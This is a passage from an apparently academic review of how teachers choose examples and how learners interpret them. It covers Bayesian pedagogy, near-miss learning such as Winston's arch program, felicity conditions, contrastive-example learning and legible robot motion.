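Ouyang and Frank then gave these examples to two simple programs, a literal learner that favored short rules fitting the labels and a pragmatic learner built on it. The pragmatic program generally did better, and in one setting it gave the correct rule a probability of 80%, compared with the literal program's 25%. At α = 1, the value in all of Shafto and colleagues' results, the two did equally well, so Ouyang and Frank suspect that human teachers are more selective than α = 1 implies. The test was small, since the programs had only three candidate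 rules each time.

Sometimes the lesson is only part of the example, as when a knitter uses a jumper to teach a stitch that also works for socks. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, studied this with necklaces of ten beads in two colours. The teacher had to convey three "motifs", patterns of two or three beads, by making one necklace that contained them all. For example, if the colours are 0 and 1 and the motifs are 000, 001 and 11, the necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three. The first contains only four other possible motifs and the second contains six, so the first, simpler necklace gives a learner fewer wrong motifs to infer.

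The 151 teachers made simpler necklaces than random selection would have produced. The pedagogical model did too, although nothing in it favours simplicity directly, but its necklaces were less simple than the teachers'. To teach 00, 100 and 101, for example, people tended to make 0010010100, in which the motifs follow one another from the left, whereas the model favoured 1000000101. The best account of the teachers' choices combined the model with an expectation that learners would read from left to right. Neither that expectation nor a preference for simplicity fitted as well without the model's reasoning about learners.

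Ham and colleagues then showed 295 learners necklaces from human teachers, from the model and from random selection, without telling them which were which. The learners identified the most motifs from the human teachers' necklaces and the fewest from the random ones. When they had to make new necklaces, the human teachers' examples gave them a clear advantage over random ones, but the model's did not. People were better teachers than the model, probably because they anticipated habits in how learners read examples, which the model left out.

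Learners still found only about one motif in three. A simulated learner that assumed random selection did slightly better, averaging 1.17 motifs against the learners' 0.99. The experiment is good evidence that teachers choose helpful examples, but little evidence that learners consider why the teacher chose them.

Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, found a similar imbalance. They had 60 people place keys on trays in on-screen rooms so that a visitor could tell which door each key opened. In the literal model, a designer chooses a tray on a short route to the right door. In the pragmatic model, the designer also avoids trays that are just as close to a wrong door. People's placements correlated at .95 with the pragmatic model and only .32 with the literal one. But when 50 other people judged which door each key opened, their answers correlated at .95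 with a pragmatic model and .91 with a literal one, which relied on distance alone.

Visitors can usually choose well by assuming that a key opens a nearby door, so their choices in most rooms don't show whether they think about the designer. A room with the key on a central tray, equally far from two doors, can test this. Visitors to that room leaned towards door 2, as the pragmatic model predicts, since a designer who meant door 1 could have used the trays on the left.

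### What teachers overlook

A teacher can rule out every misunderstanding she has thought of and still miss others. Some people who saw the five-digit strings in Ouyang and Frank's study decided that the digits had to be in increasing order.

In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) studied this kind of failure in an experiment. A machine lit up whenever blocks B and E were both on top of it, whatever other blocks were there. Twenty people who knew this rule had to give a beginner at least three examples, and they gave eight on average. Their average confidence that the examples would work was 6.05 on a seven-point scale.

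Ten beginners learned from each teacher's examples and then predicted what the machine would do with each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks. Only half made at most one mistake. The rest were right 70.6% of the time, which Aboody and colleagues take as a sign of partial learning because it is above chance. However, the machine stays off for 23 of the 31 combinations, so anyone who always answered "off" would have scored 74%. About half of the wrong explanations named the wrong blocks. The others gave the wrong kind of rule, such as that the distance between blocks mattered or that their letters had to spell a word.

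To check the quality of the examples, the researchers gave them to a simulated pragmatic learner. When the learner considered only 30 simple rules, such as "B and E" or "B or D", it found the right one for 15 of the 20 teachers. When it considered 120 rules, including some like "B, together with either C or E", it found the right one for only five. A literal learner did nearly as well, which suggests that the choice of rules to consider mattered more here than reasoning about the teacher.

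Aboody and colleagues then showed the same examples to 200 new beginners, who had first seen two similar machines that depended only on which blocks were on top. The average score rose from about 85% to 92%, and explanations that gave the wrong kind of rule fell from 45 to 7. Explanations that named the wrong blocks fell only from 42 to 39. The teachers had therefore chosen reasonable examples for someone who already knew what sort of rule to look for, but had not realised how many other ideas a beginner might have.

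Feedback gives teachers a chance to discover such ideas. In two online experiments with 312 adults, Chen, Palacci and colleagues (2024, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*) found that teachers take learners' background knowledge into account and adjust their examples in response to feedback. The kind of feedback matters too. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), people taught artificial learners, one of which modelled the teacher's beliefs about it and chose its feedback accordingly. People gave that learner more informative examples and tended to finish teaching it sooner, though the difference in speed was only marginally significant. Many still said they could not tell the learners apart or found them equally easy to teach.

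Teachers do not always give a learner the most informative response. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, had 243 people guide a learner towards one of 64 objects, which differed in six features such as shape and colour. The teachers could only rate each of the learner's choices, from "very bad" to "very good". The learner, in fact a computer program, first got the shape right, then both shape and colour. Its next choice also had two correct features, but which two depended on the version of the experiment.

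People gave their lowest rating, an average of −1.32 on a scale from −2 to 2, to a choice with two newly correct features, which a teacher who wanted to convey as much information as possible would rate highest. The average was −0.93 if the learner had kept the colour and found one new feature, and −0.27 if it had kept the shape and found one. Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers try to establish common ground before they move on. They also cite a 2020 study by Popp and Gureckis, in which teachers asked learners more questions than an optimal model would have. But teachers might give much the same ratings if they simply marked a learner down for dropping features they had already approved. By then they had approved the shape twice and the colour once.

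People are also only moderately good at recognising helpful examples. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (2021) used a model of teaching to select images that would help people predict an AI system's judgements. When participants chose between sets of examples, they clearly preferred helpful sets to misleading ones, but only slightly to random ones.

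### Reasoning or rules of thumb

People can choose good examples without working out what a learner will think. A teacher who follows the rule "mark the corners" when teaching rectangles will make the same choices as one who solves the model's equations. Shafto and colleagues accept this, since their model describes only the outcome of the reasoning. When they explain why it helps to have taught first, they even assume that people remember good examples instead of reasoning through every step.

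*The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (2026) takes the objection further. Many accounts hold that teaching depends on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know and believe. The article argues that these accounts confuse the purpose of teaching, which is to help others learn, with how teachers achieve it. Some animals teach by following simple rules, and people may often do the same.

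If people do use rules about boundaries, they need different ones for different tasks. In a 1997 study by Avrahami and colleagues, participants taught categories of semicircles that were hard to tell apart near the dividing line. They mostly chose examples well away from that line, whereas teachers in the rectangle game put outside points right next to the edge. Shafto and colleagues showed that their model also predicts a preference for distant examples when the learner may misjudge what she sees. A teacher who thought about the learner's likely mistakes would make both choices without needing separate rules.

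Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, tried to separate the two strategies. In their task, a learner looks for the most rewarding route through a network without knowing all of its links, and a teacher offers guidance. The teacher can infer from the route which links the learner doesn't know, or can follow a simple rule that ignores what the learner knows, such as pointing out large rewards. The human teachers used a mixture, and the most effective ones reasoned about what the learner knew. A workshop version of the work reports that people adapt how they think to avoid mental effort. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, later fitted both kinds of strategy to language models.

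Brain imaging provides some evidence that teachers reason about learners. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues (2023) scanned 28 people while they chose examples to teach the answers to multiple-choice questions. Brain regions involved in thinking about other people's minds represented what learners would believe. This makes it less likely that the teachers relied on a rule that ignored the learner, but they could have thought about the learner's beliefs without supposing that the learner was also thinking about them.

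None of these experiments establishes how many rounds of this reasoning people do. In their model, Ham and colleagues repeated the steps until the probabilities stopped changing, while Ying and colleagues stopped at a designer who imagines a literal visitor. Both models predicted people's choices well.

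## Near misses and contrasting examples

The almost-matching strings that teachers made up in Ouyang and Frank's study are near misses. A near miss is a negative example that differs from a positive one in a single respect that matters. Patrick Winston built a program around near misses for his 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. The program learned what an arch is from a teacher who showed it scenes of children's blocks, one at a time.

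### Winston's arch learner

Winston went through the program's steps in *Lecture 15* of a 2010 MIT course. The program first turns each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as "the left upright supports the top", leaving out details like the height of the blocks and marks on their surfaces. The network for the first arch, two upright bricks with a white brick across them, becomes the program's starting description. The program can't yet tell which facts in that description matter.

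The teacher then shows a scene in which the uprights no longer support the top, and says it is not an arch. The program compares the two descriptions and finds that only the support relations are missing, so it changes "supports" to "must support". Next the teacher puts the top back but pushes the uprights together. The only difference now is that the uprights touch, so the program adds "must not touch".

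Further examples of arches always widen the description, while near misses always narrow it. After an arch with a red top, the program accepts a red or white top. After one with a blue top, it accepts any colour, provided that red, white and blue are the only colours in its world. When the teacher replaces the top brick with a wedge and says that this is still an arch, the program could generalize to any toy, or any physical object, but it makes the most cautious choice and accepts only a brick or a wedge.

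The first near miss removed two support relations, one for each upright, but Winston counts them as one kind of difference. Whether a change counts as a single difference therefore depends on how the program describes the scene. If the program had also recorded the height of the top brick, taking that brick down would have changed both its support and its height.

### Two differences at once

Suppose the teacher's first negative example had the top on the floor and the uprights touching. The program could not determine whether the missing support, the touching uprights or both made the scene a negative example.

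*Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts* (VanLehn, 1989) describes the general problem of a learner whose concept wrongly covers a negative example. The learner has to add just enough conditions to exclude it. If the negative example lacks only one of the facts true of the positive examples, there is only one condition to add. If it lacks several, any of them might do. Sometimes only a combination works. For example, a learner whose concept is "there is a red block" may find that a red block on a green block, which stands on a table, is a negative example. Adding either "and it is on something" or "and there is a table" does not exclude this scene. The learner has to combine the two conditions, so that the red block must be directly on the table.

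VanLehn's learning program, Sierra, usually had 30 to 150 conditions to choose from and often took 30 hours or more to process a few negative examples. A faster way of checking each combination cut this to a minute or two, although the number of combinations still grew exponentially.

A learner can also track what remains uncertain. The University of Edinburgh's *WINSTO*, a version of the arch program, stores two descriptions. The lower one starts as a particular arch and the upper one starts empty. The program requests more arches and near misses until the two coincide.

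### Felicity conditions

Winston's program relies on the teacher to change one thing at a time. Conventions that a learner may assume a teacher keeps are called felicity conditions. The philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the term for conventions in conversation, and VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, applied it to arithmetic lessons. He proposed that students expect three things:

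- A lesson introduces at most one new alternative, such as what to do when the top digit is smaller than the bottom one.
- The examples are correct instances of what the lesson teaches.
- The examples show all the work, including steps that students will later do in their heads.

The first condition matters because, if a concept may contain any number of "or"s, a list of the examples seen so far always fits, and a learner would need every possible example to rule out all such lists. A student who expects only one new alternative per lesson has to look for what the lesson's examples have in common.

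Lessons that keep to the conditions may still fail because their examples vary too little. When students borrow in subtraction, they should take one from the next column to the left. Some always take it from the leftmost column instead, so for 365 − 109 they reduce the 3 and get 166. In a sample of 375 students with systematic errors, six did this. Every curriculum VanLehn knew introduced borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19, where the next column is also the leftmost. A single three-column example would have distinguished the two rules. "Always take it from the tens column" fits the same lessons equally well, but VanLehn knew of no student who had learned it, so what students conclude also depends on which rules they find natural.

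VanLehn (1988) later tested the first condition directly in *Felicity Conditions for Cognitive Skill Acquisition*. Fifteen fourth-graders learned two methods of multiplication from a tutor, one for multipliers such as 50 and one for multipliers such as 45. Eight learned the methods in separate lessons and seven learned them together. The rate of errors and questions during the lessons was much the same in both groups (11% of opportunities, against 9%), although breaking the convention should have confused the second group. On new problems that combined the methods, such as multiplying by 407, the students who had learned them separately mixed them up at 38% of opportunities, against 10% for those who had learned them together.

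VanLehn suggests that students who practised one method at a time could repeat what they had done on the previous problem, while those who practised both had to learn from the contrast between neighbouring problems which method to use. He also notes that the tutor corrected mistakes at once and announced each new method, which may have made lesson boundaries unnecessary. Under his revised condition, students should generalise rather than add an alternative, unless the teacher says to add one. The study was small, and classrooms may differ. *Getting Out of Order* (2010) likewise concludes that teaching several things in a lesson is safer when someone is there to clear up confusion.

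### How many examples a contrast saves

Suppose the owner of the household robot wants it to lay a breakfast tray, which can hold any combination of ten items. She requires a cup and a spoon and does not mind whether the other eight are there. A hypothesis is a set of required items, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses, from "nothing is required" to "all ten are required".

She first shows an acceptable tray holding only the cup and the spoon. This rules out every hypothesis that requires any of the other eight items. She then shows two near misses, each with one of the required items removed.

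| Tray | Her verdict | What could still be required | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | Any set of items | 1,024 |
| Cup and spoon | Acceptable | Nothing, cup, spoon, or both | 4 |
| Spoon only | Not acceptable | Cup, or both | 2 |
| Cup only | Not acceptable | Both | 1 |

In general, if k of n features are required, a positive example with every irrelevant feature absent leaves 2ᵏ hypotheses. Each near miss then halves that number, so k + 1 examples identify the concept. The total depends only on k, so the same three trays would be enough even if there were a hundred items.

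If at least one feature is irrelevant, a literal learner needs at least one rejected tray for each required item, plus an acceptable tray. To rule out "only the spoon is required", for example, the robot has to see a rejected tray that has the spoon but not the cup. Only an acceptable tray can show that the other items are optional.

By the same arithmetic, a rejected example is less informative when it changes several things at once. If the owner follows her first tray with an empty one and rejects it, the robot learns only that at least one of the two items is required. This rules out the hypothesis that neither is required and leaves three others, whereas removing just one item would have left two. A rejected example that differs from the first in d features rules out only one in 2ᵈ of the remaining hypotheses, which is half for one difference and 1/32 for five.

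A pragmatic learner may need only the first tray. If the owner had required only the cup, she could have left the spoon off as well, so keeping it suggests that it matters. If she shows only acceptable trays, all 1,024 hypotheses have equal priors and α is 1, the literal robot assigns a 25% probability to both items being required. One round of the teacher and learner equations raises the probability to 75% for each item on the tray and 56% for both. After ten rounds, the probability for both is 91%, and it approaches 100% with further rounds.

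This works only if she removed everything she could. Suppose she photographs this morning's tray, which also has a napkin and a jar of jam. The literal robot gives each of the 16 remaining hypotheses, including the right one, about 6%. After one round of reasoning, the pragmatic robot gives "all four are required" 32% and the right answer only 3.5%. After ten rounds, the figures are 83% and 0.2%. The robot mistakes items she merely left on the tray for requirements, and it becomes more confident in this mistake as it places more trust in her choice.

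### Features that cannot be switched off

The owner can leave out the spoon to show that it is irrelevant, but she can't leave out the cup's colour. To show that colour is irrelevant, she has to vary it, as Winston's teacher did by painting the top of the arch.

Suppose ten features each have four possible values, and a hypothesis either fixes a feature's value or leaves it open. That gives 5¹⁰ hypotheses, or nearly ten million. The first positive example reduces them to 1,024, because each feature is either fixed at the value shown or left open. If two features matter, a second positive example that changes the other eight leaves four hypotheses, and two near misses then identify the right one. Having no "off" value therefore adds one example, for a total of k + 2. A pragmatic learner could stop after the two positive examples, because if one of the unchanged features didn't matter, the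 teacher would have changed it too.

This count assumes that two colours are enough to show that any colour will do. Winston's program instead accepted only the colours it had been shown. If a learner allows any list of colours, the teacher has to show every acceptable colour, which is the same difficulty that arises with "or".

### Learners who know how a contrast is selected

*Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many examples a learner needs if it knows the rule for selecting contrasts. In the paper's model, the learner picks an object x and asks whether it fits the concept. An oracle, which always answers correctly, gives the label of x and a second labeled object, x′. The oracle must choose x′ from the contrast set CS(x, C), which depends on x and the true concept C.

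The learner discards any candidate concept that mislabels either object. It also discards any candidate C′ for which x′ is not in CS(x, C′), because the oracle would not have offered x′ if C′ were true. This second test is pragmatic reasoning with a fixed rule instead of probabilities.

The paper concentrates on two rules for choosing a contrasting example. In the minimum distance model, the oracle gives the object closest to x that has a different label. In the proximity model, the learner also names a radius, and the oracle gives any object within that radius of x that has the opposite label, or reports that there is none. For on/off features, the distance is the number of features that differ.

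The breakfast tray shows how much the rule can add. The robot asks about an empty tray. The owner says it is not acceptable and shows the nearest acceptable tray, which holds just a cup and a spoon. From the labels alone, the robot would have three hypotheses left: the tray needs a cup, a spoon, or both. But if only the cup were required, the nearest acceptable tray would have held only the cup. The same argument rules out "only the spoon", so the robot learns that both are required from one question, however many items there are. Without contrasts, it might have to ask about ten trays. If the owner could show any acceptable tray within a given radius, the robot could find the smallest acceptable tray by repeatedly halving the range of possible radii, which takes at most four questions.

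The table gives the worst-case number of questions for several kinds of concept. Where ε appears, it is the error the learner will tolerate, and the entries are rates of growth, not exact counts.

| Concept | Labels only | Contrast within a radius | Nearest contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required items among m | m | log m (growth rate) | 1 |
| Cut-off point on a line | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) | 1 |
| Box in q dimensions | q log(1/ε) | Between log(1/ε) and log(q/ε) | 2 |
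| Whether an odd number of certain features are on, among m | m | m − 1 or m | m − 1 or m |

When the learner is trying to find a cut-off point, the nearest contrasting example is the cut-off point itself. When the learner is trying to find a box, it asks about two opposite corners of the whole space, and the nearest contrasting examples are the corresponding corners of the box.

Contrasts are nearly useless for the odd-number concept. Changing any relevant feature reverses the label, so the oracle can always change the same one and reveal nothing about the rest. Rules with exceptions, such as "unacceptable if there is a napkin, otherwise acceptable if there is a cup, otherwise unacceptable", can be even worse. Mansouri and colleagues proved that for rules of this kind with m features, the learner can still need at least 2ᵐ⁻² − 1 questions (255 for ten features) even when given the nearest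 contrast.

A different measure of distance may reduce the number of questions a learner needs, but only up to a point. Suppose a learner without contrasts goes through all the objects in an order of its own choosing, predicting each label before being told the answer. Let M be the smallest limit on its mistakes that it can guarantee. Whatever the measure of distance, a learner that is given nearest contrasts needs at least M/2 questions in the worst case. The proof shows that the first learner can simulate the second. To find the nearest contrast to x, it goes outward from x, predicting x's label for each object until it makes a mistake. Each simulated question therefore adds at most two mistakes, one on x and one on its contrast.

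The bound applies to nearest contrasts, but not to every rule the oracle and the learner might agree on. If they could choose any rule, they could use contrasts as a code, like the owner's left-hand and right-hand camera angles, and the learner could identify any concept on a countably infinite list with a single question. The researchers therefore restrict most of their results to rules based on a natural distance.

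They acknowledge that perfect knowledge of the rule is often too much to assume. The assumption is realistic when one program writes programs and another checks them, because the designer controls both. If the checker always returns the smallest input on which a candidate program fails, the writer can rule out every program that disagrees with the candidate on a smaller input. A person asked for the closest acceptable tray may overlook it, and a robot that takes her answer as exact will then make the same mistake as with the leftover napkin. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (2026) extends the model to an oracle that returns an altered version of the nearest contrasting example. The alteration depends on how far the original example is from the boundary between the two labels.

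### Near misses as explanations

Near misses can also help people understand a concept a machine has learned. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss Approach* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) cites earlier psychological work which found that a light bulb is easier to explain by contrast with a candle than with a cat.

Their algorithm, GENME, starts from a learned rule and a case that fits it. For instance, the rule might be that A is the grandfather of B if A is male, A is a parent of C, and C is a parent of B. Ian is Kate's grandfather because he is male and the father of Tom, who is Kate's father. GENME replaces part of the rule with its opposite and looks for people who fit the altered rule but not the original. Changing "male" to "female" gives Jodie, Kate's grandmother, and shows that sex matters. Changing "parent" to "child" in both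 places gives Mat, Ian's grandson, and shows that the direction of the relationship matters. GENME ranks these cases by how many people from the original explanation it had to replace, so Jodie is a nearer miss than Mat.

The user has to specify which terms are opposites and which must change together. In *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses*, Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid this requirement in a medical application, where such terms can be hard to specify. Their system explains why a video shows pain rather than disgust, two easily confused facial expressions. It describes each video as a set of facial movements, or of relations between them, such as the brows lowering while the eyes begin to close. It then picks the most similar videos from the other class and lists the differences. One of its two measures of similarity is the number of features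 two videos share, divided by the number that appear in either.

Explanations based on near misses were shorter than those based on less similar videos. This is almost guaranteed, since similar sets have fewer differences to list. The researchers planned to test whether the shorter explanations help people learn to recognise pain.

### Changing the scene instead of the robot

People who correct a robot usually change several things at once without meaning to. Someone who pulls a robot's arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the edge of the table, lengthen its path and change its posture. In Ngui, McBeth and Amato's *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person edits the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion, but with the laptop moved out of its way. Since the motion is unchanged, the correction must concern the laptop.

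The researchers' system, FERRET, learns from both kinds of correction. Each correction is a trace, a series of states that runs from bad to acceptable, and the system learns a cost that falls along the way. In one test, the robot needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When the traces moved only the robot, every model assigned a high cost to the area where the laptop and the cup had first stood, and none learned that the laptop was the problem. When the traces moved the laptop away from the cup, one version of FERRET learned a cost close to the true one. Two other versions avoided too wide an area, and an older method that learns from robot movements did not connect the cost with the laptop.

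The successful version uses only each object's position relative to the robot's hand. The two versions that avoided too wide an area can also use relations between objects. Moving the laptop changes its distance from the cup and the table as well as from the robot, so the edit identifies the object but not which of its relations is important. The successful version has fewer relations to rule out.

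In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The researchers used equal numbers of traces for an open cup and a closed one, and marked the closed-cup traces to show that no position was better than another. The two versions that use relations between objects came close to zero error for the closed cup, while the older method, which has no information about whether a cup is open, learned to treat both cups the same.

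Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and left a study of users for later. Their results show what the models can learn from isolated changes, but people may not make such changes on their own. If someone put away the laptop and the cup together, the robot couldn't tell which had been in the way.

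## How showing a task differs from doing it

Photographs and breakfast trays are static examples. People also teach by carrying out a task while someone watches, and then each movement is evidence of what the teacher wants. *Showing versus Doing*, the paper by Ho and colleagues that supplied the even-numbers example, compares cooking a chicken for dinner with showing a beginner how to cook one. A cook who is teaching might make sure the beginner sees her wash her hands after handling the raw chicken, to convey that raw meat must not touch other food.

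### From doing to showing

Their model is a chain of three equations:

P_doing(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) × P(R)

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

The first rule, called a softmax, describes someone who does a task without considering who is watching. R is her reward function, and Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. λ sets how often she takes a worse action. When λ is near zero, she almost always takes the best action, and when it is very high, she acts almost at random.

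The second equation is Bayes' rule for a literal learner who watches a trajectory j (a whole sequence of states and actions). The trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The third equation is the pedagogic teacher's equation, with trajectories in place of photographs.

Suppose the owner of the household robot carries a cup across a kitchen floor of six squares, in two rows of three. She starts in the middle of the near row. The tray is in the far left corner and the shelf is in the far right corner. The robot thinks she is equally likely to be going to either, and expects a wrong step to be a tenth as likely as a right one. She can reach the tray by stepping left and then forward, or forward and then left. If she were going to the shelf, left and then forward would be two wrong steps. Forward and then left would be only one, because her first step suits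 both destinations. The first route favours the tray by 100 to 1 and leaves the robot 99% sure of it, while the second favours it by 10 to 1 and leaves the robot 91% sure.

When choosing between these two routes, an owner who is showing the task takes the first 52% of the time at α = 1 and 70% at α = 10. The preference is slight at α = 1 because the owner's arrival at the tray reveals the answer on either route. Ho and colleagues prove that a preference of this kind follows for any softmax doer in a similar grid.

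People also favour the more informative route when showing a task. In the first of two experiments, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online to move around a grid with three possible goals, and analysed data from 59. Participants doing the task earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Those showing it had to show a partner where the goal was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. For two of the goals, one direct route was better evidence than the other, as in the kitchen. In three trials with each of these goals, participants showing the task took the more informative route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those doing it.

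The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people showing the task changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for people just doing it. Ho and colleagues suggest that those showing the task wanted to signal that they were heading directly for the goal. Nobody could move diagonally, so a zigzag was the closest they could get to a straight line.

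### Teaching which tiles are safe

Showing should matter more when the learner has to apply the lesson to a new situation. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Communication in Action* that if a learner only needs to repeat the same task, the teacher can do it well and let the learner copy her.

The second experiment in *Showing versus Doing* therefore used a rule about colours. Another 60 participants, two of them later excluded, crossed a grid to reach a yellow goal. White tiles were always safe. The other three colours, orange, purple and cyan, could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the showing group also knew that a partner would watch them and then cross a different grid.

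Doers took efficient routes, while showers made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and looped back over tiles they had already crossed. Showers revisited tiles 1.38 times per round on average, compared with 0.10 for doers. The two groups won about the same number of points, since extra steps on safe tiles lost no points. The showers were not just moving more randomly, because the model of showing fitted them better than the model of doing even when λ was raised to make the model of doing choose worse actions more often.

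Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the person is simply doing the task. The algorithm recovered reward functions closer to the true ones from people showing the task than from people doing it. The same was true of demonstrations they generated with their two models.

This makes sense because someone who is just doing the task and never steps on purple may be avoiding it or may have had no reason to go there. Someone who loops over orange and cyan to show the task, but keeps off purple, is more clearly avoiding it. Her demonstration is also designed for a literal learner, which is what a standard IRL algorithm is. The result doesn't show whether an algorithm that expected to be taught would do even better. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan later reanalysed the same data to address that question.

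### Planning what the observer will believe

The equation for showing has two weaknesses. It scores a trajectory only by what the observer will believe at the end, so an owner who followed it would cross the kitchen ten times if that made the robot slightly surer. It also requires a list of trajectories to compare, and that list grows quickly with their length. Four possible moves at each step give up to 262,144 sequences of nine steps and about 10¹⁵ of 25. The researchers capped trajectories at 7 to 11 steps when they fitted the model, but some participants took more than 25.

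Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced this equation with a plan that the shower makes step by step. Each step earns her

r_show = r_task + κ × (b_after − b_before)

Here r_task is the ordinary reward, and b is the observer's belief in the true reward function before or after the step. The weight κ measures how much she cares about teaching, and when κ = 0 she is a doer.

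For example, an observer who starts with eight equally likely reward functions gives the true one a probability of 1/8. If κ is 10, a detour that raises this to 1/2 is worth 3.75 points. If each step costs a point, the shower will go two steps out of her way for it, but not four. (This leaves out the model's discount, which makes later rewards count for less.)

The demonstrator chooses each step based on both her position and the observer's current belief. When she steps off an orange tile and back on, she is where she started, but the observer is now surer that orange is safe. Because these count as different situations, her plan can include loops without listing whole trajectories. The loops can also end, because each repetition changes the observer's belief less as the observer approaches certainty. If the outcome of a step depends on chance, the demonstrator can respond to what happened,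 which she couldn't do if she had chosen a complete trajectory in advance.

The model is harder to compute because beliefs vary continuously, so the researchers have to approximate them with a limited set of values. It also assumes that the demonstrator knows exactly what the observer believes at every moment, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true.

In a test of the new model on the coloured-tile data, taking the observer's beliefs into account significantly improved the fit for seven of the eight reward functions among people showing the task, but for only one among those doing it.

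They then showed each of the 464 demonstrations to four new people, who judged which colours were safe. They told two of the four that the demonstrator was trying to teach them. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator really was trying to teach, and 1.14 times as high when the observer believed so. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right 86% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. The belief improved accuracy less than real teaching did, but it raised confidence by nearly the same amount, 3.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with 3.3.

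### Taking a risk to make a point

Someone could produce many of these detours by following a simple rule, such as "repeat whatever is informative". In a further experiment, Ho and colleagues looked for behaviour that would make sense only if the demonstrator expected the observer to reason about her intentions.

Eighty people crossed a grid that had red tiles, which carried a ten-point penalty, and green "jumper" tiles. A strong jumper moved the player two squares three times in four and one square otherwise. A weak jumper did the reverse. Players who were showing the task had to convey to a partner which kind of jumper the grid contained. They could jump repeatedly, so that the partner could count how often they moved two squares, or they could try to jump over a red tile. The average penalty for trying this is 2.5 points with a strong jumper and 7.5 with a weak one, so an observer who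 considers the player's intentions will take the attempt as a sign that the jumper is strong, even if it fails. An observer who only counts outcomes will learn no more from a risky jump than from a safe one.

The researchers simulated demonstrators for both kinds of observer. Both simulated demonstrators jumped more than someone just doing the task would, but only the one designed for an observer who considers intentions took more risky jumps. People showing the task also jumped more and took more risky jumps. The odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high for them as for people just doing the task.

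When 320 other people watched the recordings, their odds of identifying the jumpers correctly were more than twice as high if the player had been showing the task rather than just doing it. Telling observers that the player was trying to teach them made no difference this time. Ho and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the player's intent may have added little because observers had only two possibilities to tell apart. They also apply the model to earlier findings on how infants and children respond to demonstrations.

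### Legible and efficient motion

The same reasoning applies when a person watches a robot move. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect, usually the most efficient path. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) expresses this distinction in terms of Bayes' rule, with predictable motion maximising the likelihood P(path | goal) and legible motion maximising the posterior P(goal | path).

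Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give formulas for the observer's inference and for how legible a path is:

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

S is the starting point, Q is the robot's current position, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching goal G from a given point. The observer favours whichever goal the robot has made the most progress towards. Legibility is the average probability the observer gives the true goal G* along the path, with f(t) giving more weight to early moments.

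For example, a robot hand might reach for the right-hand one of two bottles that stand 40 cm ahead of it, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right. Each 10 cm of travel counts as one unit of effort, and an observer initially considers both bottles equally likely. Halfway along a straight path, she is only 61% sure that the hand is going for the right-hand bottle. If the hand instead swings out to a point 15 cm right of centre, she is 76% sure, but the whole movement is about 46 cm long rather than 41 cm.

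Legible motion can also be efficient. In the six-square kitchen, both routes to the tray take two steps, but a first step to the left makes the robot 91% sure of the destination, while a first step forward leaves it at 50%. In a corridor, moving efficiently towards one end rules out the other. When a robot is reaching for the middle one of three bottles in a row, a straight reach is both the most efficient and the most legible, because swinging to either side would suggest another bottle.

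Dragan and Srinivasa compared efficient and legible paths in a study with 432 people. Participants watched videos of a moving dot, a robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for efficient ones, a statistically significant but small effect.

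Other participants imagined a path before watching, then rated how well the real one matched it. Efficient paths matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, each described something different. One thought HERB's hand was so big that reaching straight ahead would knock over the other object. The formulas depend on what the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimise, and people may have very different ideas about that when the robot is unfamiliar.

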